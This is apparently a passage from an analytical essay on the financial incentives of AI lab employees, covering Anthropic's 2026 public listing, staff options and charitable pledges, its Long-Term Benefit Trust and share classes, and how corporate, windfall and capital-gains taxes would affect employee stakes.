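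The law changed more slowly than the companies did. Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who advised the group behind the open letter, noted that whistleblower protections typically cover reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry AI researchers involve no crime. California narrowed this gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or inside the company, and from using contracts to prevent such reports, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would go further by protecting former employees too and by preventing employees from signing away their rights. Both measures concern reports to officials or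 within the company, so a former employee who wants to warn the public through a newspaper, as Kokotajlo did, would still depend largely on her contract and on her old employer's promise not to enforce it.

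## Anthropic's stock options, charitable pledges and public offering

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so its staff no longer need a tender offer to turn equity into cash. Before listing, the company had to disclose how much equity its option holders had and who would control it. Equity and control are linked because employees apparently get votes on some matters in proportion to the equity they promise to charity.

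### What staff held at the listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Seven weeks earlier, on 30 September, its option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by VCCircle. Their options had an average exercise price of $2.91. About $73 billion of the gains, or 61 per cent, came from vested options that holders could exercise immediately.

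The number of RSUs is less well sourced. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) gives 1.77 billion options and 1.07 billion unvested RSUs. The site is a weak source on its own, but its numbers are consistent with those from better sources. A gain of $119 billion on 1.77 billion options is about $67 per option, which implies a share price of about $70 at the end of September. That price is plausible because it falls between the $58.90 that investors paid in May and the $83 offering price.

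If the counts are right, the options were worth about $142 billion at the offering price, after subtracting the cost of exercising them, and the RSUs were worth about $89 billion. The total is $231 billion, not counting shares that staff already owned outright. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so that is an average of nearly $44 million each. Hardly anyone's stake is close to the average, though, and some of the options probably belong to people who have left.

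The value of an employee's equity depends far more on when she joined than on the size of her first grant. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024, at that year's average exercise price of $1.30, would have about 769,000 options, worth $63 million at $83 a share. A colleague who received $1 million of RSUs at the May 2026 price would have about 17,000, worth $1.4 million. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its present staff joined too late to receive the cheapest options.

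Anthropic did not disclose how the equity was divided among individuals, and the published counts of newly rich employees are estimates from models. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders hold at least $100 million each. Sacra's estimate of roughly 2,800 people with at least $1 million counts only vested equity and includes former staff, so the two figures do not directly conflict, but they allow very different distributions. Hill's 598 employees would together hold at least $60 billion, equal to about a quarter of the value of all the options and RSUs, while Sacra's 2,800 people could hold as little as $2.8 billion.

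Hill's number equals nearly two-thirds of the whole staff at the end of 2024, but it is possible if most early employees received enough options and sold few of them in Anthropic's earlier private sales. Reaching $100 million requires only about 1.2 million options. Options that Anthropic granted through 2023, and that were still outstanding at the end of that year, had an average exercise price of 52 cents, so a grant on about $630,000 of stock would have been enough.

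### When staff can sell

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading. They can sell up to another 35 per cent after Anthropic publishes its results for the 2026 financial year. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says this second sale can follow the first quarterly results, which is probably the same announcement.

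After that, most staff must schedule their sales in advance under a *10b5-1 plan*, named after the SEC rule that permits it. Employees agree in writing how many shares they will sell, at what price and on what date. The SEC requires them to wait at least 30 days after making the plan before the first sale, and Anthropic has extended the wait to 60 days for many employees. Other large technology companies usually require such plans only for senior managers and bar other employees from trading during certain periods.

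An engineer with 100,000 vested shares could sell 10,000 on the first day, for $830,000 at the offering price, and 35,000 after the results, for about $2.9 million if the price has not changed. She would need a plan for the remaining 55,000.

Suppose the following May she learns that a new model has failed a safety test and that Anthropic will postpone its release. The price drops by a fifth in June, when the company announces the delay. Selling her 55,000 shares in May would have avoided a loss of about $913,000. That would be illegal insider trading, but it might be hard to detect. Under the 60-day rule, a sale she schedules in May cannot happen before July, when everyone knows about the delay. She also has little to gain from hurrying a launch to raise the price for a few weeks, because once the price rises, it is too late to schedule a sale that would benefit.

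The rule is weaker against events that staff can see coming. Someone with a sale already scheduled for 1 July would like a successful launch in June better than one in August. She can reduce this temptation by spreading her sales over a year, so that no single date matters much. (She also loses the legal protection of the plan if she had inside information when she made it.)

The two early opportunities don't have this safeguard. Everyone can sell up to 35 per cent of their holdings after the same set of results, so they share an interest in the price at that moment, much as OpenAI's staff did before a tender. If bad news lowered the price by a tenth just before then, the engineer would receive about $290,000 less for her 35,000 shares. But the pressure should be milder than at OpenAI, because the sale doesn't depend on a single outside buyer who could withdraw, as Thrive could have done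 in November 2023, and she can decline to sell and make a plan instead.

The rules keep her from basing her sales on what she knows this month. They don't change how much she gains over several years if Anthropic keeps growing, so she has just as much reason to want a higher valuation.

Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser at Aspiriant, told Business Insider that executives could discuss internal finances and other sensitive developments more freely with staff who cannot trade on what they hear. If that openness extends to safety problems, more people will know enough to object to a release.

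### What a pledge does to an employee's interest in the price

Anthropic also encourages its staff to donate equity to charity. Employees who joined before 17 May 2024 may pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company matches their pledges three to one. Later hires may pledge up to a quarter, with a one-to-one match.

The table compares two employees who each hold 100,000 vested shares and pledge the maximum. It assumes that Anthropic matches in shares and that the charities keep them for now.

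| | Joined before 17 May 2024 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares added by Anthropic | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares the employee keeps | 50,000 ($4.2 million) | 75,000 ($6.2 million) |
| Shares for her causes | 200,000 ($16.6 million) | 50,000 ($4.2 million) |
| Her own gain if the price rises by $10 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Her causes' gain if the price rises by $10 | $2 million | $500,000 |

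Without a pledge, either employee would gain $1 million from the same rise. The pledge halves the earlier hire's private gain to $500,000, but she and her causes together gain $2.5 million, and she might care about that total.

Whether her interest in the price has grown or shrunk depends on how much she values a dollar for her causes compared with a dollar for herself. Let N be her vested shares, f the fraction she pledges, m the match (3 or 1) and w the value she puts on a charitable dollar, where 1 means that she values it as highly as her own. Then:

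value to her of a $1 rise in the price = N × [(1 − f) + w × f × (1 + m)]

This equals N, its value before the pledge, when w = 1/(1 + m), which is 0.25 for the earlier hire. If she values a charitable dollar at more than 25 cents of her own money, the pledge increases her interest in the share price. For the later hire, the threshold is 50 cents.

The same threshold determines whether the pledge is worth making. If an employee gives up one dollar so that her causes receive four, she is better off by her own values only if she values a charitable dollar at more than 25 cents. The pledge therefore reduces an employee's interest in the share price if she pledges mainly for the tax deduction or because her colleagues do, but not if she is among those most likely to pledge out of generosity.

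The effect grows with wealth, because an employee's personal reason to want a higher valuation weakens as she gets richer but her charitable reason does not. An engineer who already has $50 million may not care much about another $10 million for herself, but a charity that buys malaria nets can use a second $10 million almost as well as the first.

A good objection is that someone who gives to reduce the dangers of AI would have a reason to oppose a reckless launch even if her causes stood to gain millions from a higher share price. The launch could do more damage than her money could repair. But this objection works only if she recognises that the launch is reckless. An employee who expects a higher share price to save lives through her donations has a respectable reason to give the launch the benefit of the doubt, and she may find that bias harder to notice in herself than plain greed.

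A charity could end this interest by selling the shares as soon as it received them. But until the employee hands them over, the size of her gift depends on the price.

The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, though they can revoke the pledge. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists Dario Amodei's holding at the end of September as 245 million shares, including options. At $83 a share, they were worth about $20.4 billion. Like each of his co-founders, he sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, less than 2 per cent of his stake. If he gives away 80 per cent, about $16.3 billion goes to charity and he keeps $4.1 billion. With that split, a 10 per cent rise in the share price would add about $400 million to his own fortune and $1.6 billion to his gifts.

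Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The fund's shares have no general vote, but those hoping for its grants stand to benefit if the share price rises.

### The trust, the founders and the employees' votes

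The listing left Anthropic with five classes of stock, and the classes that matter most for control carry no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general stockholder vote |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | The other 49.9% |
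| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust had four of its five trustees in place at the listing, including its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

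The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general stockholder vote elects three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article co-written with a bot but based on the final prospectus. One of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, and without that seat the trust would fill only three, the same number as the general vote.

The trustees do not run the company. They cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can choose directors who might. To stop a dangerous release, they would have to persuade the board or replace enough of its members.

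The founders' power comes from the single Class F share, which always carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them can decide. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A founder can give away 98 per cent of their stock and still keep that vote, so the 80 per cent pledges do not reduce the founders' control.

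Founder control is fairly common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. The employees' Class E shares, however, have few precedents.

Anthropic describes Class E on the front page of its prospectus as voting "only on certain limited matters". A month before the filing, The Information reported that the shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). The blogger thezvi, who went through the filing section by section, gives the fullest account. In his reading, Anthropic allots Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, and the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A tie-breaking vote between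 the founders and the trust would fit that reading. But this is one blogger's interpretation of a long legal document, and its importance depends on which of the trust's decisions the founders and staff can reverse and how large a majority of employees they need.

If pledges do determine the votes, employees who joined before 17 May 2024 will dominate them, even though they make up less than a fifth of the staff. They can pledge twice as large a share of their vested stock as later hires can, and they have usually had more time to vest. A new engineer who worries about the pace of development but has little vested equity to pledge will have almost no influence on the vote.

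These arrangements can end. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment and the Class E shares expire. The trust would keep its power to elect directors, while founders and employees would no longer have special votes. But thezvi expects this to happen only well after the date by which Anthropic expects AI to have transformed the world, which would leave founders and staff with the final say during the years that worry people most.

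### Whether the override protects the mission

OpenAI's experience is the best argument for letting founders and staff overrule the trust. In November 2023, its directors, who had no financial stake, gave way when the staff threatened to leave. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's investors and clients spent that weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it could not, but no charter can force researchers to stay. If employees have a vote, however, they might settle a dispute with the trust under known rules instead of threatening to resign together.

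The trustees could also be wrong. They appoint one another, and only one of the four comes from the natural sciences. To thezvi, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the founders may sometimes be more cautious than the trustees. They left OpenAI partly over safety questions, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes Anthropic calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". An override would let the founders correct a board that had begun to put profit first.

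The way Anthropic allots employee votes slightly strengthens this case. Staff who have given away half their vested equity have at least shown that they care about something besides their own wealth, and nobody can buy their votes, because Class E shares carry no right to profits.

One argument against letting founders and employees overrule the trust is that they are owners, while the trustees are meant to have no financial stake. The trustees' independence matters most when they want something that would cost the owners a lot of money, such as a long delay to a model that is ready to sell. If founders and employees can overrule them then, that independence protects the public only when caution costs the owners little.

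Pledges don't remove this conflict. Suppose the trust elects directors who postpone a major model for a year, and the share price falls by a fifth. If Amodei keeps his pledge, he loses about $800 million of his own money and his causes lose $3.3 billion. The earlier hire in the table loses $830,000, and her causes lose $3.3 million. If the override allows it, both might vote to replace those directors and sincerely believe they were doing it for other people.

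Long before the listing, the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown that the trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders disliked. Morley and colleagues had presented the stockholders' power to override the trustees as a safeguard for investors, and had designed the required majority to grow as the technology became more powerful.

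The new arrangement is probably safer than that one. Outside investors now hold at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote and cannot win a general vote if four founders oppose them. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside owners, do not vote on general matters. An investment fund has an obligation to its clients and little reason to accept a loss for other people's benefit. The founders and staff also care about the share price, but their reputations, friendships and convictions are tied to the company's stated purpose, and many of them took the job because of it.

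The arrangement is weaker than a trust that nobody could overrule, though such a trust might fail in other ways. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors: Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's later accused its parent company of dismissing its chief executive because he supported the brand's political activism. Three companies are too few to show which design works best.

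The founders also have influence that doesn't depend on an override. Because the trust controls Anthropic, the company is exempt from the Nasdaq rule that requires an independent nominating committee, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, KSL reports. The trustees must notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee, though they don't need its consent. Amodei, a founder with about $20 billion of stock, will therefore hear who is under consideration before the choice is final.

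## How a tax on corporate profits reaches an employee's stake

When Anthropic's share price rises, its founders, its staff and the charities they have promised shares to all gain. The price depends largely on profits the company has yet to earn. If investors expected Congress to tax those profits more heavily, they would pay less for a share today, and employees would be poorer, perhaps years before Anthropic paid any of the tax. Economists call this fall in the share price the *capitalisation* of the tax.

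### From the tax rate to the share price

A dollar of profit that arrives in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, because an investor could earn a return on today's dollar in the meantime. Suppose a company will earn π₁ before tax next year, π₂ the year after, and so on, that the government takes a fraction t of each year's profit, and that investors want a yearly return of r. The company's value is then:

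V = (1 − t) × [π₁/(1 + r) + π₂/(1 + r)² + π₃/(1 + r)³ + …]

The tax rate appears only in the factor at the front. If Congress permanently raises the rate from t to t′ and nothing else changes, the sum in brackets stays the same, so:

new value ÷ old value = (1 − t′)/(1 − t)

The federal rate on corporate profits is 21 per cent, which leaves the owners $79 of every $100. At 28 per cent, the rate President Obama once proposed, they would keep $72, and the company's value would fall by 7/79, or about 9 per cent. At 35 per cent, the rate until the end of 2017, they would keep $65, and the value would fall by about 18 per cent. The company's growth rate does not affect these percentages, so a fast-growing AI lab and an old railway would lose the same share of their value if both paid the full rate on all their profits.

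Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 per cent on their second day of trading. They had closed the first day at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and Zinner gives the next day's close as $88.91. The fall reduced the value of an engineer's 100,000 shares by $826,000. Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains* links the fall to doubts about whether AI will repay what companies are spending on it, turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia, and extra shares sold by the banks that ran the offering, and does not mention any change in tax.

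A rise in the corporate tax rate to 28 per cent would cost staff a lot of money, but no more than a bad day on the market. The price may recover after a bad day, whereas a permanent tax would also reduce the gain from any later success. If a new model improved Anthropic's prospects enough to add $100 billion to its value at the present rate, the same improvement would add about $91 billion at 28 per cent.

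The formula leaves out any response by the company. After a tax rise, a lab might raise its prices or build fewer data centres, and either would change the profits in the formula, so the formula gives only a reasonable first estimate of how much of the tax the owners bear.

### What each form of equity loses

The larger rise, from 21 to 35 per cent, would lower Anthropic's share price from the offering price of $83 to $83 × 65/79, or about $68.29. The table shows the effect on different holdings, using intrinsic values for options.

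| Holding | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, or one RSU | $83.00 | $68.29 | 18% |
| Option with an exercise price of $2.91 | $80.09 | $65.38 | 18% |
| Option with an exercise price of $60 | $23.00 | $8.29 | 64% |
| Capped PPUs that would be worth $30 million without the cap | $20 million | $20 million | None |
| New grant of $1 million in RSUs | 12,048 units | 14,643 units | None |

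Each share and each option loses the same $14.71. For an option with an exercise price of $2.91, the average at Anthropic, the percentage loss is close to that on a share. An option with an exercise price of $60 loses 64 per cent of its intrinsic value. If that option has years left to run, its market price would fall by less than 64 per cent, because a buyer would also pay for the chance that the shares recover. Anthropic can't have many options outstanding at $60 when its average is as low as $2.91, so this case matters more for a lab that grants options late in its growth.

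OpenAI's old profit participation units differ because their payout is capped, so the tax may not reduce it. In the table, the tax lowers the uncapped value from $30 million to about $24.7 million, still above the $20 million cap. The holder would lose money only if the corporate rate exceeded 47 per cent. Units still years from payout would lose some value, since the tax might keep them from reaching the cap.

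New hires are protected in another way, because a grant fixed in dollars contains more units when the share price is lower. A recruit with 14,643 units at $68.29 gains as much from a 10 per cent rise as she would with 12,048 units at $83. This protection dilutes the stakes of existing owners, including longer-serving staff, because the company gives away about 21 per cent more shares for the same hiring budget. It also depends on the company still offering $1 million, which it might not do if the tax left it with less to spend.

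### Taxes on exceptional profits

A government could instead tax only the profits of an AI company that succeeds beyond all normal expectations. Suppose investors think a lab has a 10 per cent chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and a 90 per cent chance of ending up at $0.5 trillion. Its expected value is:

0.1 × $10 trillion + 0.9 × $0.5 trillion = $1.45 trillion

Now suppose the government announces a levy of 50 per cent on whatever profits lift the company's value above $2 trillion. In the successful case, the owners keep the first $2 trillion and half of the remaining $8 trillion, or $6 trillion in all:

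0.1 × $6 trillion + 0.9 × $0.5 trillion = $1.05 trillion

The lab's expected value falls by 28 per cent, even though it will probably never pay the tax. If it had about 18 billion shares, as Anthropic does, the share price would drop from roughly $81 to $58.

The levy also changes the relative rewards of different outcomes. If a project raises the chance of the $10 trillion outcome from 10 to 11 per cent, it adds $95 billion to the company's expected value without the levy and $55 billion with it, which is 42 per cent less. An ordinary profits tax that reduced the company's total value by 28 per cent, as the levy does, would leave $69 billion of the gain. For each dollar of lost share value, a levy on exceptional profits therefore reduces the reward for pursuing the best outcome more than an ordinary profits tax does. It also takes nothing from an employee whose company does well without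 earning exceptional profits.

Intrinsic value is a poor guide to what options are worth here. An option with a $60 strike price would have no intrinsic value once the share price fell to $58, but its holder would still have a one-in-ten chance of a share worth $333. The levy would cut the option's expected payoff from about $50 (a tenth of the difference between $556 and $60) to about $27.

The best-known design of this kind is voluntary. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits, on a scale tied to the size of the world economy:

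| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Donated from each extra dollar |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1 cent |
| 1% to 10% | 20 cents |
| Above 10% | 50 cents |

*The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when it projects gross world product at $268 trillion. The company would owe $24 billion at the 1 per cent rate and $464 billion at the 20 per cent rate, a total of about a tenth of its profit. The paper assumes that a company in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of earning that much, and it estimates the expected cost of the promise at $649 million, using a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. (Standard discounting on those assumptions gives about $100 million.) It compares the promise to a grant of stock options, which is cheap when the company makes it but can turn out to be worth billions.

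The clause would barely affect the stakes in the $10 trillion example. A company worth that much might earn $400 billion a year. If gross world product were $120 trillion, roughly its present level, the company would owe 1 per cent of the $280 billion above the threshold, or $2.8 billion, which is less than 1 per cent of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to have a reason to earn more, and they worried that a heavier obligation would let rivals who had not signed pull ahead. These are sensible aims for a voluntary scheme, but they also keep the clause from reducing the financial reward for winning a race until profits are extremely large. They conceded that it might be better overall for governments to tax windfalls, but argued that a promise needs only the agreement of individual companies and that its proceeds could more easily go to people in other countries.

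American politicians have proposed more immediate measures. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a windfall profits tax and a higher corporate rate, but many of its options do not depend on profit. Progressives' proposals in the summer of 2026 ranged from a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, to a tax on the energy that data centres use (Roll Call, *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren favours the energy tax, with larger data centres paying more (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). A bill in September would spend the proceeds of a token tax on things such as housing construction and child care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026).

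A tax on use can reach an employee's stake sooner than a tax on profits, because a company owes it even while losing money. How much it costs the owners depends on whether customers will pay higher prices. A lab with $100 billion of sales and $20 billion of profit before tax would owe $5 billion under a 5 per cent tax on sales. That would remove a quarter of its profit if it couldn't raise its prices, and very little if it could.

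Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would tax AI companies' stock instead of their profits. Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would owe a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in stock, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a critical account of the bill's text, says that companies would create new shares for the Treasury until it owned half. If Anthropic had 18 billion shares, it would have to issue another 18 billion. Each old share would then carry half its former claim on profits, and an $83 share would be worth about $41.50. Congress would have to raise the corporate tax rate from 21 per cent to 60.5 per cent to reduce the share's value by the same amount.

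The bill would also tax shares issued later, to keep the government's stake at half. For every 100 shares a company granted to a new engineer, it would have to give the Treasury 100 more. The engineer could still receive $1 million of stock, but the grant would cost the existing owners twice as much. The share price might also fall by more than half, because a federal commission would vote the Treasury's shares and could block decisions that investors wanted.

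### What weakens the link

Ramzanali writes that OpenAI and Anthropic currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A higher rate would therefore cost them nothing this year and would affect staff only through investors' expectations about later years.

Once a company becomes profitable, it can use its past losses to reduce the tax it owes. Under current law, these losses can generally offset up to 80 per cent of a year's taxable income. A higher tax rate makes them more valuable. OpenAI's operating losses for 2024 and 2025 came to $29.7 billion. If all of that counted as a loss for tax, it would save the company $6.2 billion at a 21 per cent rate and $10.4 billion at 35 per cent. At a valuation of $852 billion, the higher rate would cost about $151 billion under the formula, so the extra $4.2 billion in savings would offset less than 3 per cent of that cost.

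Staff equity itself provides a larger deduction. When an employee exercises an ordinary stock option or receives shares under an RSU, US law generally treats the gain as pay, and the company deducts it from its profits as it does salaries. If all of the $119 billion in paper gains that VCCircle reported for Anthropic's option holders were deductible, the company would save 21 per cent of that amount in tax, or about $25 billion. The actual saving could be much smaller, because companies usually get no deduction for incentive stock options, which qualify for special tax treatment, and the law restricts deductions for top executives' pay. Only about $73 billion of the gains had vested, so Anthropic could have saved at most about $15 billion by then, even if every holder had exercised.

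At 35 per cent, the same $119 billion in deductions would save nearly $42 billion in tax. The additional $17 billion would offset about 6 per cent of the $266 billion loss in value that the formula gives for a company worth $1.5 trillion. The actual offset would be somewhat smaller, because the options would lose value along with the shares. Past losses and staff equity can keep a lab's tax bill near zero for several years but do little to protect its valuation. Investors who pay $1.5 trillion for Anthropic must be expecting profits far larger than these deductions.

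A permanent tax on corporate profits takes the same fraction of distant profits as of near ones, even though distant profits are worth less today. How far away the profits are matters when investors think the tax is temporary. Suppose Congress raises the rate from 21 to 35 per cent for exactly ten years. A mature company with steady profits, whose investors want a 10 per cent return, gets about 61 per cent of its value from those ten years, so its value falls by about 11 per cent. A lab that will first owe tax in the eleventh year loses no value from the increase.

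American corporate tax rates change, so investors in a lab with distant profits have to guess what several future Congresses will do. If they think there is an even chance that a later Congress will reverse the increase before it costs the lab anything, the value falls from $83 to about $75.65 instead of $68.29, which is half the drop. I expect this doubt to weaken the tax's effect on an employee's stake more than the deductions do.

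 The deductions can be worked out from a company's accounts, whereas nobody knows the tax law of 2040.

Investors may also lower the price before a law passes. If they gave the permanent rise to 35 per cent a 30 per cent chance, the share would already trade at about $78.59, and it would fall by $10.30 on the day the rise became certain, instead of the full $14.71. The fall on that day can therefore understate the total effect of the tax rise.

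The November 2026 midterm elections made a tax rise more likely, but still not probable. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but that the direction of their AI policy is still unclear. President Trump could veto a tax bill, and neither majority is large enough to override him without Republican votes.

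Finally, a shortage of shares for sale may affect the price for a while. Anthropic's offering covered only about 6 per cent of the company. Mint reports that investors wanted seven times as many shares as were available and that more than half of institutional bidders got none. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed the same day 13 per cent lower, a bigger move than the formula gives for a tax rate of 28 per cent. Buyers who want the only listed company of its kind, or who hope to resell within weeks, may give little thought to taxes in the 2030s. That should change as more shares reach the market. The National reports that PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the stock, with employees and other holders free to sell in stages.

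A private company's share price can take longer to reflect a tax increase than a public company's. OpenAI's August 2026 buyback used a valuation from March. If Congress had raised the corporate rate in June, the employees who sold could still have received the old price, and only those who kept their shares would have borne the loss.

### How share prices and pay responded to past tax changes

Donald Trump's election in 2016 was an unusually good test of whether investors capitalise taxes, meaning that they price expected future taxes into shares. He wanted to cut the corporate rate from 35 to 15 per cent, and on the morning of the vote a betting market gave him a 17 per cent chance of winning. *Company Stock Reacts to the 2016 Election Shock* (Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler, 2017) compares companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. If investors capitalise taxes, companies that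 paid high rates should have gained more from the news than those that paid low rates.

The researchers measured each company's abnormal return, which is its actual return minus the return predicted by its usual relationship with the market. They compared companies within the same industry, allowing for size, growth and profitability. Each extra percentage point of profit that a company had been paying in cash taxes was associated with an abnormal return 0.032 percentage points higher on the day after the election. They found a larger effect using the tax rate that companies disclose in their accounts, with each extra point associated with an abnormal return 0.133 percentage points higher by the end of the year.

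By that second measure, a company with a 35 per cent rate outperformed one with a 10 per cent rate by about 3.3 percentage points. The direction fits the formula, but a certain and permanent cut would produce a much larger gap. If the rate fell from 35 to 21 per cent, as it eventually did, a fully taxed company should gain about 22 per cent. A company paying 10 per cent, whose bill fell in the same proportion, should gain about 4 per cent. That 17-point gap is five times what the researchers observed.

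The measured figure of a fifth probably understates how much of a tax change reaches the share price. In late 2016, investors did not know how large the cut would be or whether Congress would pass it. A company's tax rate in one year is also only a rough guide to its rate in later years, which makes the measured effect smaller than the true one. Wagner, Zeckhauser and Ziegler (2018), in *Unequal Rewards to Firms*, found that high-tax companies gained again between the bill's start in the House and its final passage, so investors had evidently not priced in the whole cut the year before.

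The result for companies with past losses is the most relevant to AI labs. The tax cut made those losses less valuable because each dollar of past losses would save less tax. Wagner and colleagues found that a company's first-day return was 0.226 percentage points lower for every percentage point of past losses relative to its assets. A tax rise should make past losses more valuable, which would offset part of the harm to a company like OpenAI. But most companies in the index were profitable, and none resembled a lab whose value depends almost entirely on future profits, so the study is better evidence that investors notice such details than of how much a lab's shares would move.

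Employees can also gain or lose through their pay. In *Corporate Tax Cuts, Firm Growth, and Workers' Earnings*, Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues (2026) used federal tax records from 2013 to 2019 to study who benefited from the 2017 tax cut. They compared C corporations, which pay the corporate tax and whose top rate fell from 35 to 21 per cent, with S corporations, whose owners pay the tax on profits themselves and received a smaller cut. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law changed. Of the income gains that followed, 60 per cent went to owners, 8 per cent to executives and 32 per cent to other highly paid workers, with no measurable gain for low-paid workers.

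If a tax rise had the opposite effect on pay from a tax cut, an AI researcher would lose both as an owner and as a highly paid employee. The company might offer her a smaller raise, or give the next recruit a grant of $900,000 instead of $1 million. Such reductions would undo some of the protection that grants fixed in dollars appear to give. But companies may not cut pay after a tax rise as readily as they increase it after a tax cut, especially while rivals are bidding for the same few researchers.

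The study is also of limited use here because it excluded publicly traded companies and those with more than $10 billion in sales, and measured effects over only two years. Economists also disagree about the size of the 2017 law's effects. The Congressional Research Service's *Economic Effects of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act* concludes that the research as a whole does not show significant effects on the economy, and warns that some studies may have picked up differences in growth that predated the law. This dispute is mainly about investment and wages. A tax cut could make shareholders richer without changing either, so the dispute does less to undermine the evidence on share prices.

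### Taxes on the employee's own gains

A government could reduce what staff gain from a higher valuation by taxing that gain directly. This would work whether or not the company had profits, and whether or not investors expected the law to last until it did.

The top federal rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 per cent, including a surcharge on investment income. An employee who sells 10,000 shares after the price rises by $10 keeps $76,200 of the $100,000 gain. If Congress raised the rate by 14 points, to 37.8 per cent, she would keep $62,200, or 18 per cent less. Raising the corporate rate by 14 points would reduce her gain by about the same proportion, but that loss is much less certain. If Congress did both, she would lose about a third of her after-tax gain, because the share price would rise less and she would then pay a higher rate on the smaller gain.

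The higher rate would also reduce her after-tax loss if the price fell by $10, from $76,200 to $62,200, because she would owe less tax on her remaining gain. It would therefore make both a success and a failure matter less to her.

Who would pay more under a higher capital-gains rate depends on the kind of equity. An early Anthropic employee who exercised her options at a low price has a large capital gain, so the increase would raise her tax. RSU holders owe ordinary income tax, at a top federal rate of 37 per cent, on the full value of their shares when they receive them, so a higher capital-gains rate would affect only growth after that date. Based on Aspiriant's account of the tax rules, the increase at OpenAI would fall mainly on employees who received units before the restructuring.

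Holders of staff equity also pay more in personal tax than the company saves by deducting it. If holders paid 37 per cent on the whole $119 billion of gains on Anthropic options, the government would collect about $44 billion from them, while the deduction would be worth $25 billion in corporate tax to the company.

The biggest weakness of a capital-gains tax is that employees choose when to pay it. Someone who expects a lower rate after the next election can keep her shares, which leaves her exposed to the price for longer. If Congress announced a rise a year in advance, many employees would sell before it took effect and have less at stake afterwards. An annual wealth tax, which Ramzanali also lists, would not let employees choose when to pay. At 2 per cent a year, it would take about 18 per cent of a stake over ten years if the share price did not change, although an employee at a private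 company might have no way to sell shares to pay it.

Employees can also avoid the tax on gains by giving shares away. The early Anthropic employee keeps 50,000 shares and has pledged enough for her causes to receive 200,000. If the share price rises by $10, a capital-gains tax at the present top rate reduces her own gain from $500,000 to $381,000, but her causes still gain the full $2 million. A tax on Anthropic's profits would reduce the value of all 250,000 shares. For staff who want a higher valuation mainly so they can give more away, a corporate tax therefore affects that incentive more directly than a capital-gains tax does.

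## Whether a smaller stake would change how staff act

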